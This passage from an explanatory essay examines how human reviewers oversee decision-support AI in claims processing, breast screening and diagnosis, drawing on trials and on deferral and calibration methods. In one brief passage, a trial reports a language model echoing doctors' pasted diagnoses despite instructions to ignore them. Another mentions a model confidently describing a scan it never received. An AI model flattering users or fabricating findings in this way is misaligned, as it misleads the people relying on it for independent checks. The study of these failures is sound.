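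Using a less accurate tool to keep staff alert can also lead to more errors overall. A tool that is right in 95% of cases gets 950 of 1,000 right even if nobody checks it. A tool that is right in 70% gets 300 wrong, so a reviewer would have to catch 250 of those errors, and never override a correct recommendation, to match that result. The less accurate tool therefore makes sense mainly where no better one exists and staff soon find out when it is wrong.

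### Better on average or better for everyone

Zerilli and colleagues argue that complacency about a tool stops mattering once the tool is reliable enough. Nobody supervises an automatic gearbox, for example. They describe the threshold as both "near perfect" and "better-than-human", but these can be very different standards. One of their examples is a program that predicted 75% of US Supreme Court rulings correctly, compared with 60% for a group of legal experts, but was still wrong in a quarter of cases. Using it instead of the experts would reduce errors, but a reviewer who could spot some of the remaining ones would still be useful.

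A tool can also be more accurate than people on average but less accurate for some cases. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have an unusual form of a disease. Doctors correctly diagnose 90% of each group, while a tool correctly diagnoses 96% of the patients with the ordinary form and 70% of those with the unusual form.

| Who decides | Ordinary patients right (of 900) | Unusual patients right (of 100) | Total |
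|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Tool | 864 | 70 | 934 |
| Tool for ordinary patients, doctors for unusual ones | 864 | 90 | 954 |

If the hospital went by the averages, it would give every case to the tool, and errors among the unusual patients would rise from 10 to 30. Dividing the cases would work better, but only if the hospital can recognise the unusual patients beforehand.

A hospital cannot in practice prove that a tool is better for every kind of case, because small groups provide too little evidence. If a tool makes no errors on 20 patients of one type, its true error rate for that type could still be about 14% (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The hospital therefore has to choose which groups to test, and the choice is easiest where someone already has reason to expect problems. Good candidates include patients with a collapsed lung but no chest tube yet, and any group whose past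 treatment makes its records misleading, such as the pneumonia patients with asthma.

### Splitting one decision into parts

Zerilli and colleagues call their preferred design *dynamic/complementary allocation of function*. The complementary part gives the person and the tool different jobs. At a border, an automated gate can check passports while customs officers and sniffer dogs look for drugs. The officers do not check the gate's work. Zerilli and colleagues would often also prevent people from changing the tool's output, or even from seeing it. Someone who never sees the output can't anchor on it and doesn't have to monitor a dull display. Splitting a decision into smaller parts also makes it easier to find a nearly perfect tool for one of them.

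Partial automation works only if the gate is reliable enough that nobody on duty needs to watch it. People are most likely to neglect an automated task when they have other work to do, so a customs officer who also had to monitor an unreliable gate would be likely to miss its errors. Someone still has to test the gate, but they can do this separately, when no travellers are waiting.

The dynamic part lets work pass back and forth between the person and the tool, as when a driver switches cruise control on and off. The practice should help preserve people's skills. Zerilli and colleagues warn that passing work back and forth is safe only when the person and the tool are about equally good at the task. It also conflicts with keeping people out of the tool's part, and they leave each agency to decide which matters more in its own setting.

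Some decisions are hard to split. A threat may mean one thing from a man who has made it for years and another from a man who has just learned that his wife is leaving. If VioGén assessed the threat and an officer assessed the separation, somebody would still have to combine the two assessments, and that person would again be looking at a score. Dividing a decision works better when its parts can be answered separately, such as whether a passport is valid and whether a suitcase is empty. Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation between dividing a task and better results, which gives this approach some support.

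### Accident claims in New Zealand

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) covers people injured in accidents, whoever was at fault. It receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Staff used to process every claim by hand. Zerilli and colleagues' main example of a good division of labour is the system that ACC planned to introduce in September 2018.

ACC's system puts each claim through three checkpoints. It first checks that the claim is complete and eligible. It then searches the accident description for words that place the accident in a category, such as "fall" or "rugby accident". Finally, statistical models determine whether ACC can accept the claim immediately. The system cannot decline a claim, and any claim that fails a checkpoint goes to a member of staff.

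ACC's *Statistical models to improve ACC claims approval and registration process* (2018) describes the second checkpoint differently. The categories provide data for injury prevention and for setting levies, and play no part in approval. The description does affect approval, because certain words in it lower the claim's score at the last stage. ACC added "yawn" to these words after an audit found that the model had accepted injuries that involved no outside force, although the law requires one.

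The score comes from a logistic regression based on 12 million past claims. The diagnosis counts for much more than all the other factors combined, including the delay in making the claim and how often ACC has accepted claims from the same clinic. The system accepts claims that score above a threshold. For claims just below it, a second model estimates their complexity and cost, and the system accepts the simplest ones because a closer look would not be worthwhile. Staff decide the rest.

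Some claims go to staff regardless of the other factors. If ACC has seen a diagnosis fewer than 30 times, or accepted it fewer than 20 times, the designers give it a weight of −1234.5, which is low enough to guarantee that a person decides. One doubtful diagnosis also holds up the whole claim, so a claimant with a sprained ankle and alcohol poisoning has to wait for a person to consider both.

ACC tested several thresholds on claims from the second half of 2016.

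| Share accepted automatically | Diagnoses accepted | Later declined |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12,840 | 2 |
| 50% | 64,199 | 60 |
| 80% | 102,718 | 218 |
| 90% | 115,558 | 409 |

At 90%, the automatic acceptances were 99.65% accurate. But raising the share from 80% to 90% added 12,840 acceptances, of which 191 (1.5%) were later refused, compared with 0.2% of the acceptances at 80%. An agency deciding how much to automate should look at the error rate among the cases it is about to add, which the overall accuracy does not show. ACC attributes most of the later refusals to information that arrived after registration, so the model's own error rate was lower than the refusal rate.

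Zerilli and colleagues admire the ban on automatic refusals because it turns a potentially high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one. This is true for claimants the system accepts, since a mistaken acceptance costs ACC money and gives the claimant cover. Other claimants face the same risk of refusal as before, from staff who may know that the program did not accept them.

After the launch, eHealthNews.nz reported that claimants could learn by text message within seconds that they had cover, while some had previously waited weeks for a letter. ACC's *How we assess claims* still says that the system will not decline any claims. It also says that the score is the probability that a person would accept the claim, and that claimants can see their own scores. Because the system predicts staff decisions, it will tend to repeat staff's mistakes if they have been wrong about some type of injury.

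Staff have some oversight of the automated part through an ACC procedure for checking whether the system made the correct decision from the data it had. They may find it hard to stay alert while checking, because in the 90% test only about one in 280 acceptances later became a refusal.

Referral could make staff more suspicious of a claim, and some added suspicion is justified. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 claims deserve refusal, and that the system accepts 900 claims, including three of those 40. The 100 claims referred to staff include the other 37. Staff who used to refuse one claim in 25 should now refuse more than one in three.

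Suspicion becomes unfair when staff treat the referral itself as further evidence against a claim. The system may have held the claim because the diagnosis is rare or the clinic often sends incomplete forms. If a staff member notices the incomplete form and also distrusts the claim because the system held it, they have counted the form twice. ACC could test for this by sending staff a random sample of claims that the system would have accepted, without telling them which claims these are. If staff refused more of these than they did before 2018, working through a queue of doubtful claims has probably made them too strict.

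ACC left ethnicity and gender out of the models and tested them for bias. The modelled acceptance rate for each ethnic group was between 97.1% and 98.2%. Similar rates do not prove that the model was equally accurate for every group, and they do not measure how staff treat the claims it holds.

A ban on automatic refusals protects people less when a referral can itself start a process that ends their support. In *ACC faces scrutiny over long-term exits and AI use*, Libatique reports criticism of how ACC has moved more than 10,000 long-term claimants off its books and of its use of AI to help identify cases for review. A person may still make each decision, but being selected for review can only hurt the claimant or change nothing.

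### Which cases to pass on

ACC's system passes on claims with low scores. The engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters, showed in papers published in 1957 and 1970 when a rule of this kind is the best one. Suppose that a wrong decision costs 1 and passing a case to a person costs *d*. If the tool has a chance t(x) of being right about case x, letting it decide has an expected cost of 1 − t(x). The tool should pass on the case if that is more than *d*, or in other words if

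t(x) < 1 − d

Under Chow's rule, the tool hands a case to a person when its probability of being wrong is greater than *d*, the penalty for a handover, on a scale where an error counts as 1. This penalty has to cover the reviewer's mistakes as well as their time. If a doctor is wrong 10% of the time and the hospital counts the time spent on one review as 5% of an error, then *d* is 0.15, and the tool should hand over every case in which its confidence is below 85%.

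Chow's rule takes the reviewer to be equally good at every case. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed an alternative called *learning to defer*, in which a program also learns from past cases where the person does well. If the reviewer has a chance r(x) of being right about case x, and *c* is the cost of the reviewer's time, the tool passes on the case if

r(x) − t(x) > c

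If r(x) is 0.90 for every case and *c* is 0.05, the program passes a case to the doctor when t(x) is below 0.85, as under Chow's rule. The two rules differ when the doctor is better at some cases than others. In the following example, the doctor is still right 90% of the time overall.

| Kind of case | Patients | Tool right | Doctor right | Who decides under Chow's rule | Who decides under learning to defer |
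|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 98% | 94% | Tool | Tool |
| Blurred scan | 150 | 76% | 70% | Doctor | Tool |
| History missing from the record | 150 | 88% | 98% | Tool | Doctor |
| Rare disease | 100 | 60% | 84% | Doctor | Doctor |

The tool alone would be right for 894 of the 1,000 patients and the doctor alone for 900. Chow's rule gets 909 right and learning to defer gets 933, although both send 250 patients to the doctor. Chow's rule uses some of the doctor's time on blurred scans, which the doctor reads even less accurately than the tool does. It leaves the patients with missing histories to the tool because its confidence scores for them are fairly high, although the doctor could ask these patients for their histories.

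Both rules fail when a tool is overconfident. Suppose it reports 95% confidence about the rare disease but is right only 60% of the time. Neither rule would then pass those patients on, and each would get 24 more of them wrong. Chow's rule would make 885 correct decisions, fewer than the tool alone. Learning to defer can allow for overconfidence that shows up in past cases, but not for a new kind. A language model that confidently describes a scan it never received would keep the case under either rule. Hospitals can catch some of these errors with fixed rules that ignore the tool's confidence, such as checking that the scan has arrived. ACC uses the same kind of fixed rule for rare diagnoses.

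*Changed conditions* can make accurate estimates wrong. A new scanner may alter t(x), and a new doctor may alter r(x). ACC monitors its scores and the data behind them for changes, which would reveal some of these problems. Also, once learning to defer is in use, doctors decide only the cases it passes on, so the hospital stops learning how well they would have done on the others. It could keep learning by sending doctors a small random share of all cases, though this would take extra time.

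*Overloaded reviewers* are a problem because a doctor with 50 cases waiting may be less accurate than the same doctor with ten. If the doctor's accuracy in the example fell by 12 points on every kind of case, the same referrals would produce 903 correct decisions instead of 933. Sending the patients with missing histories to the doctor would slightly reduce accuracy, since the doctor would be right about 86% of them and the tool about 88%. A daily limit on referrals would help if the system filled it with the cases where the doctor's advantage over the tool is largest, starting with the rare disease.

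Developers have applied the idea to breast screening. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes a system that refers a mammogram to a radiologist when its confidence is too low to rule out a suspicious finding. Researchers, including some from its maker, Vara, tested it on about 1.2 million past mammograms. Tests on past scans cannot measure how radiologists behave when they know a tool has sent them a scan, so trials with real patients provide better evidence.

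### One radiologist or two

Screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, although nearly all the women are healthy and many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, the largest completed trial of a different arrangement, which involved 105,934 women in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

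The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were instructed to read the mammogram before displaying the marks.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

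| Result | Reading with AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI and found 29% more cancers. They recalled 83 more women, of whom 76 had cancer. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women the radiologists did not recall, was 98.5% in both groups.

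The difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it could be due to chance, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The trial was designed to show that reading with AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it did show this. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening or never caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Somewhat reassuringly, the extra cancers did not include more of the lowest-grade growths confined to the milk ducts.

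MASAI also provides the closest evidence on whether referral changes how people judge a case. Hernström and colleagues displayed the scores hoping for a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists would miss fewer cancers in high-scoring mammograms and raise fewer false alarms about low-scoring ones. The radiologists had instructions to recall women with the very highest scores, about 1.2% of the total, unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they did not simply obey the software. The trial had no group in which radiologists read the same mammograms without seeing the scores, so it cannot show how much the scores influenced them. It also cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks.

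The benefit may have grown with experience. Radiologists with AI found about 20% more cancers among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the software and trusted it more as they learned what had happened to the women they recalled. Benefits officers and police officers seldom get such prompt feedback.

A low score could do harm if it leads the only radiologist who reads the mammogram to expect no cancer. Radiologists with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see, compared with 40 in the group without AI. That difference could be due to chance, and an earlier study of past mammograms did not suggest that these cancers tend to receive low scores. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with AI across age groups and levels of breast density, though not for cancers that had not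 spread into surrounding tissue. Nobody can check the results by ethnicity because Swedish clinics do not routinely record it, although up to 35% of the target population has an immigrant background. The trial tested only one AI system, on mammograms from one make of machine.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the software mainly directed the second radiologist's time. The Spanish trial reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) came closer to the design that Zerilli and colleagues prefer. Software classified low-risk scans as normal without any radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The trial applied both this method and ordinary double reading to the same 31,301 women. The AI method reduced the radiologists' workload by 64% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3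 per 1,000 women. It also recalled about 15% more women, which was too many to meet the trial's standard.

Women in the Spanish trial had some protection they would lose in routine use, because radiologists also read the low-risk scans as part of the ordinary method. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses an analysis of 30,724 past examinations in Norway. Using AI to select the scans that radiologists read could have reduced their reading by about 70%, but would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A programme could make up for these misses by finding more cancers in the scans its radiologists do read, as in Spain. However, this would benefit different women from those whose cancers were missed because no radiologist read their scans.

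In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The review advises against averaging the results of such trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

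England has begun a much larger trial. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has started. With more than six times as many women as MASAI, the trial could show whether AI helps with uncommon cancers, such as lobular cancers. If the screening service records ethnicity, it could also show whether AI works equally well for women of different ethnic backgrounds.

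## What the reviewer sees, and when

In the MASAI trial, radiologists had to read a mammogram before displaying the software's marks, a rule that changes only what they see at each moment. Designers can also show how sure the tool is, add a warning, explain the recommendation or offer several options instead of one. In experiments, some of these choices have helped people reject wrong advice, but they can also make people reject more correct advice.

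### Judging before the advice appears

If a recommendation anchors reviewers or tempts them to skip the check, an obvious remedy is to make them think before they see it. Doctors already used checklists and compulsory pauses to prevent hasty diagnoses. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice. They argued that an explanation on the screen does little unless something makes people engage with it, because people seldom study each recommendation and most form a general view of whether the tool is worth following.

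In one online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first, which they could then revise.

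| Result | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, people corrected more than three times as large a share of the AI's errors, though they would have done even better on those pictures without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also used good suggestions less. The averages imply that accuracy on the pictures the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. If the AI had been right more than about 80% of the time, the same two changes would have lowered overall accuracy.

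The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't favour answering first over a 30-second wait. People tended to correct fewer AI errors with the designs they liked and trusted more, which suggests that staff may ask for the interface that helps them least. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can reduce performance, and *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found forcing made automation bias worse.

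### Vets, radiographers and doctors

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other recorded its own findings before seeing the AI's assessment and could then revise them.

The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answer after seeing that the AI disagreed, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those cases. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so the group that saw its answer immediately did slightly better, even though they followed more wrong advice. Judging first took no longer. For findings that could threaten the animal's life, the order made little difference.

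People can evidently anchor on their own first answers too. In the heart-sound trial, however, people often gave up correct first answers. Many were still in training, so they may have had more reason to doubt themselves than specialists who read X-rays for a living. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, also recorded people's answers before and after they saw an AI's verdict. Correct verdicts raised accuracy by 13.4 points, while wrong ones lowered it by 4.8 points, or by 9.6 points among students.

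In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise. Both groups could also see a summary of where they and the model agreed and disagreed.

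Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's answer first and 82% when they answered first and then saw the model's, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, the doctors scored 75%, and the model alone scored 87%. Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the model first and 688 seconds with the doctor first. That gap could also be due to chance, but when Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, it grew to 92 seconds and was unlikely to be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient, the group that saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

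These results favour showing the advice first when the advice is good. They are less informative about whether doctors catch errors, because the advice contained no planted errors and a doctor who deferred to a model scoring 87% would usually have done better.

Doctors in the trial who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model tended to agree with them despite instructions to disregard those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses also appeared in the model's supposedly independent analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. A model that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is unlikely to expose errors in them. Software can avoid this by generating the model's answer before the model receives the doctor's, and hiding it until the doctor has finished.

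Even if recording a first judgement doesn't improve decisions, it can show how the advice changes reviewers' minds. Researchers routinely ask for a prediction, show the advice and then ask for a final decision so they can compare the two answers, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes. An agency could do the same with a random tenth of its cases to learn how accurate its staff are without the tool and how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing its advice. This would take a tenth of the extra time needed to do it in every case.

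### Advice only when the two disagree

A tool could also show its answer only when it differs from the one the reviewer has recorded. If a tool is right 95% of the time and a doctor 85%, with independent errors, they would disagree on 185 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, including 42 or 43 of the tool's 50 errors. The tool would be wrong in nearly one in four of the cases the doctor sees again, compared with one in 20 overall, so a second look is much more likely to be worth the time.

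This arrangement also has drawbacks. The doctor must still judge all 1,000 cases, so the tool saves little work. A doctor who gives way whenever the tool flags a disagreement ends up with the tool's answers, including all 50 errors. A doctor who expects the tool to flag disagreements may also put less effort into the first answer. If the doctor's own accuracy fell to 70%, the tool would flag no disagreement in 15 of the 50 cases it gets wrong, instead of seven or eight.

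None of the trials above tested this design. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment on a related design, in which an AI gives advice on six of eight tasks and withholds it on the other two. All of the advice is correct, so the experiment can test whether withholding advice on some tasks makes people more willing to accept it on others, but not whether they reject bad advice.

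### Showing how sure the tool is

A confidence display shows the probability that each recommendation is right, so that reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful ones. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that recommendations shown with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other value. The tool in the following example is calibrated and right in 950 of 1,000 cases.

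| Confidence shown | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 693 | 7 |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 77% | 100 | 77 | 23 |

A reviewer with time to study 100 cases would find 23 errors among the least confident recommendations, but only about five in a random selection.

A reviewer can also use the displayed confidence to decide when to stop deferring. Suppose the doctor is right in 85% of the cases at each level of confidence, and the errors are again independent. When the two disagree, the tool is right 95% of the time if it shows 99% confidence, 61% if it shows 90%, and 37% if it shows 77%. The doctor should therefore defer to the tool at 99% and 90%, and keep their own answer at 77%. This would produce 958 correct decisions instead of 950, without any new evidence about the patients.

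A tool that is right 95% of the time and shows 95% for every case is calibrated, but it doesn't help the reviewer choose which cases to check. Many neural networks are also overconfident. Developers can correct this by testing the network on cases they have set aside. If it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 95%, the display should show 80% instead. The correction works only while new cases resemble the old ones. It also holds only on average, so a tool can be calibrated across all patients but badly overconfident about those with a rare disease.

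The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. In Bansal, Wu and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative were right 82% of the time alone and 89% with an AI that displayed corrected confidence scores. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. This is a clear case of complementarity, but every group with an AI saw its confidence, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the display. In the experiment with meals, a note that appeared when the AI was unsure made no clear difference. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average effect either.

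### A traffic light from other models

A tool's own confidence is a poor guide to errors it makes confidently, so designers can ask other models to assess its answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning based on such assessments in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores even though, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

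In the new trial, 72 physicians with AI training received six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group also saw a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

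Under the trial's registered plan, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the light's colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if all three models are 100% confident, and orange otherwise. If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, ratings of 100%, 90% and 65% would average 85% and turn the light red.

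GPT-5.1 also produces the advice, so the plan has only two outside checks. If GPT-5.1 rated its own wrong answer at 100%, the other two models' ratings would have to average below 85% to produce a red light in this example.

A gain of 7.6 points is large for such a small addition, but it doesn't show how many more errors the physicians caught, because the score averages all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those would have risen by about 15 points, but some of it may have come from the light reassuring physicians about sound advice. The trial also can't separate the light's effect from the accuracy statement's. According to the plan, each session lasted about 75 minutes whether or not physicians saw the light, so any extra time on red cases had to come from the others.

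Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which makes suspicion much more useful than it would be in a clinic. When a tool is right 95% of the time, a warning that makes doctors more suspicious reduces total errors only if it raises the catch rate more than 19 times as much as the false-override rate.

### When the other models share the error

Planted errors are probably easier for the rating models to detect than natural ones. Researchers invented the planted errors, so the models had no particular tendency to make them. Kim and colleagues found that when models err on their own, they often make the same mistake. An error they share may get an orange or green light.

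Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. The light turns red for 25 of them and for 75 correct recommendations. It does not turn red for the other 25 errors because the rating models make the same mistakes. One in four recommendations with a red light is wrong, so the light is worth heeding. Suppose also that doctors caught half of all errors before the light was introduced and now catch 90% of those with a red light. They will catch more errors overall than before only if they still catch more than 10% of the errors without one (0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 25 = 25).

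Doctors will probably catch fewer of the errors that have no red light, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator often missed events that their aid failed to announce. A hospital could measure this loss by tracking how often doctors override wrong recommendations marked green or orange, separately from those marked red.

Adding a fourth or fifth language model would help only if it made different mistakes from the others. A check that uses other information, such as a fixed rule that confirms a scan has arrived, is more promising.

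### Explanations that persuade

A reviewer who gets a warning still has to work out what is wrong, and an explanation should make that easier. If a display had shown that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk from pneumonia, a doctor could have spotted the mistake at a glance.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations improve on a plain recommendation with a confidence score. Besides the beer reviews, participants judged book reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people were at each task, so participants had no obvious reason to favor its answers or their own. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the words that had most influenced the AI or a short written argument for its answer.

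No type of explanation clearly improved overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 88% of the time with the AI's highlighted words and 89% without them. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Even highlights chosen by a person worked no better than the AI's.

Book reviews were a partial exception. There, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its errors were obvious to them. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not clearly improve.

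### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that many explanations fail because people weigh the effort of checking against the expected gain, and reading an explanation often takes about as much effort as doing the task.

Their argument can be put as a simple rule. If *e* is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *v* is what catching an error is worth to the reviewer and *k* is the effort of a check, the reviewer will check when

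k < ev

Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong and a reviewer considers catching an error worth an hour's work. Checking a recommendation is then worthwhile only if it takes less than three minutes. An explanation that shortens a ten-minute check to two minutes will lead the reviewer to check, but one that shortens it to nine minutes will not.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of moves such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

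In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, the path reduced these mistakes because following it was much easier than solving the maze. The written moves were hard to follow and did not help. Colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall eliminated the mistakes, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

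These results fit those of Bansal and colleagues. Highlighted words in a beer review save little effort, since a person can read the whole review in seconds, and they don't prove that the AI's answer is right. With a maze, a person can confirm the AI's answer by checking that its path crosses no walls.

Few explanations in courts or hospitals offer such proof. A list of the factors behind a VioGén rating cannot show whether a woman is safe. But some parts of a decision are easier to check. If a drafted ruling in Nevada linked each factual claim to the relevant minute of the hearing and each legal claim to the text of the law, a referee could verify them much faster than by starting from the whole record. Checking the links would reveal a wrong citation but not a document the system had missed.

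### Reasons from a language model

Language models can easily write an argument for any recommendation, but that argument may still be hard to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a short answer, as step-by-step reasoning or as a list of five possible diagnoses with comments. The advice contained GPT-4's own errors rather than planted ones.

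| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |

(The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, "followed" refers to the first diagnosis.)

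Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did best, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify GPT-4's errors. The figures give this conclusion only limited support. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained mistakes (94%) than when it didn't (91%), which is hard to explain if they were checking the steps.

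Much of the benefit may have come from better advice and greater willingness to accept it. GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but disappeared among the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so following it more often would have raised their scores even if they had checked nothing.

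The reasoning averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the short answer, so it took perhaps half a minute longer to read. That is a small delay for a difficult scan, but it adds up to considerable time across hundreds of routine cases. Jones and colleagues also found that arguments can be persuasive when they are wrong.

### A short list with a known success rate

When three diagnoses are plausible, a tool could show all three and let the reviewer choose. *Conformal prediction* is a method for deciding how long such a list must be. The hospital sets α (alpha), the largest share of cases in which the list may omit the right diagnosis. If α is 0.1, the list's coverage, the share of cases in which it includes the right diagnosis, should be at least 90%.

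Developers then take *n* past cases with known answers that they did not use for training. For each one, they calculate a score from the probability *p* that the tool gave to the right answer:

s = 1 − p(right answer)

An option's score is 1 − p(option), so a high score for the right answer means the tool considered it unlikely. The threshold *q* is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the right answers' scores are sorted from lowest to highest. For each new case, the tool lists every option whose score is no higher than *q*.

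With 99 past cases and an α of 0.1, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If a new patient comes from the same population, the score for their correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99 old scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold, which puts the correct diagnosis on the list. This holds even if the tool's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor tool will produce longer lists.

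Suppose the 90th score is 0.85. The tool then lists every diagnosis to which it gives a probability of at least 15%.

| Patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Blood clot | Asthma | List shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 5% | 2% | 1% | Pneumonia |
| Second | 45% | 30% | 18% | 7% | Pneumonia, heart failure, blood clot |

A longer list means the case was harder for the tool. The 90% coverage guarantee applies to patients overall, not to each kind of patient. If the lists include the right diagnosis for 94% of 900 ordinary patients and 54% of 100 unusual ones, overall coverage is still 90%. The guarantee also lapses when conditions change, so a new scanner could cause the lists to miss the right diagnosis more often without getting longer.

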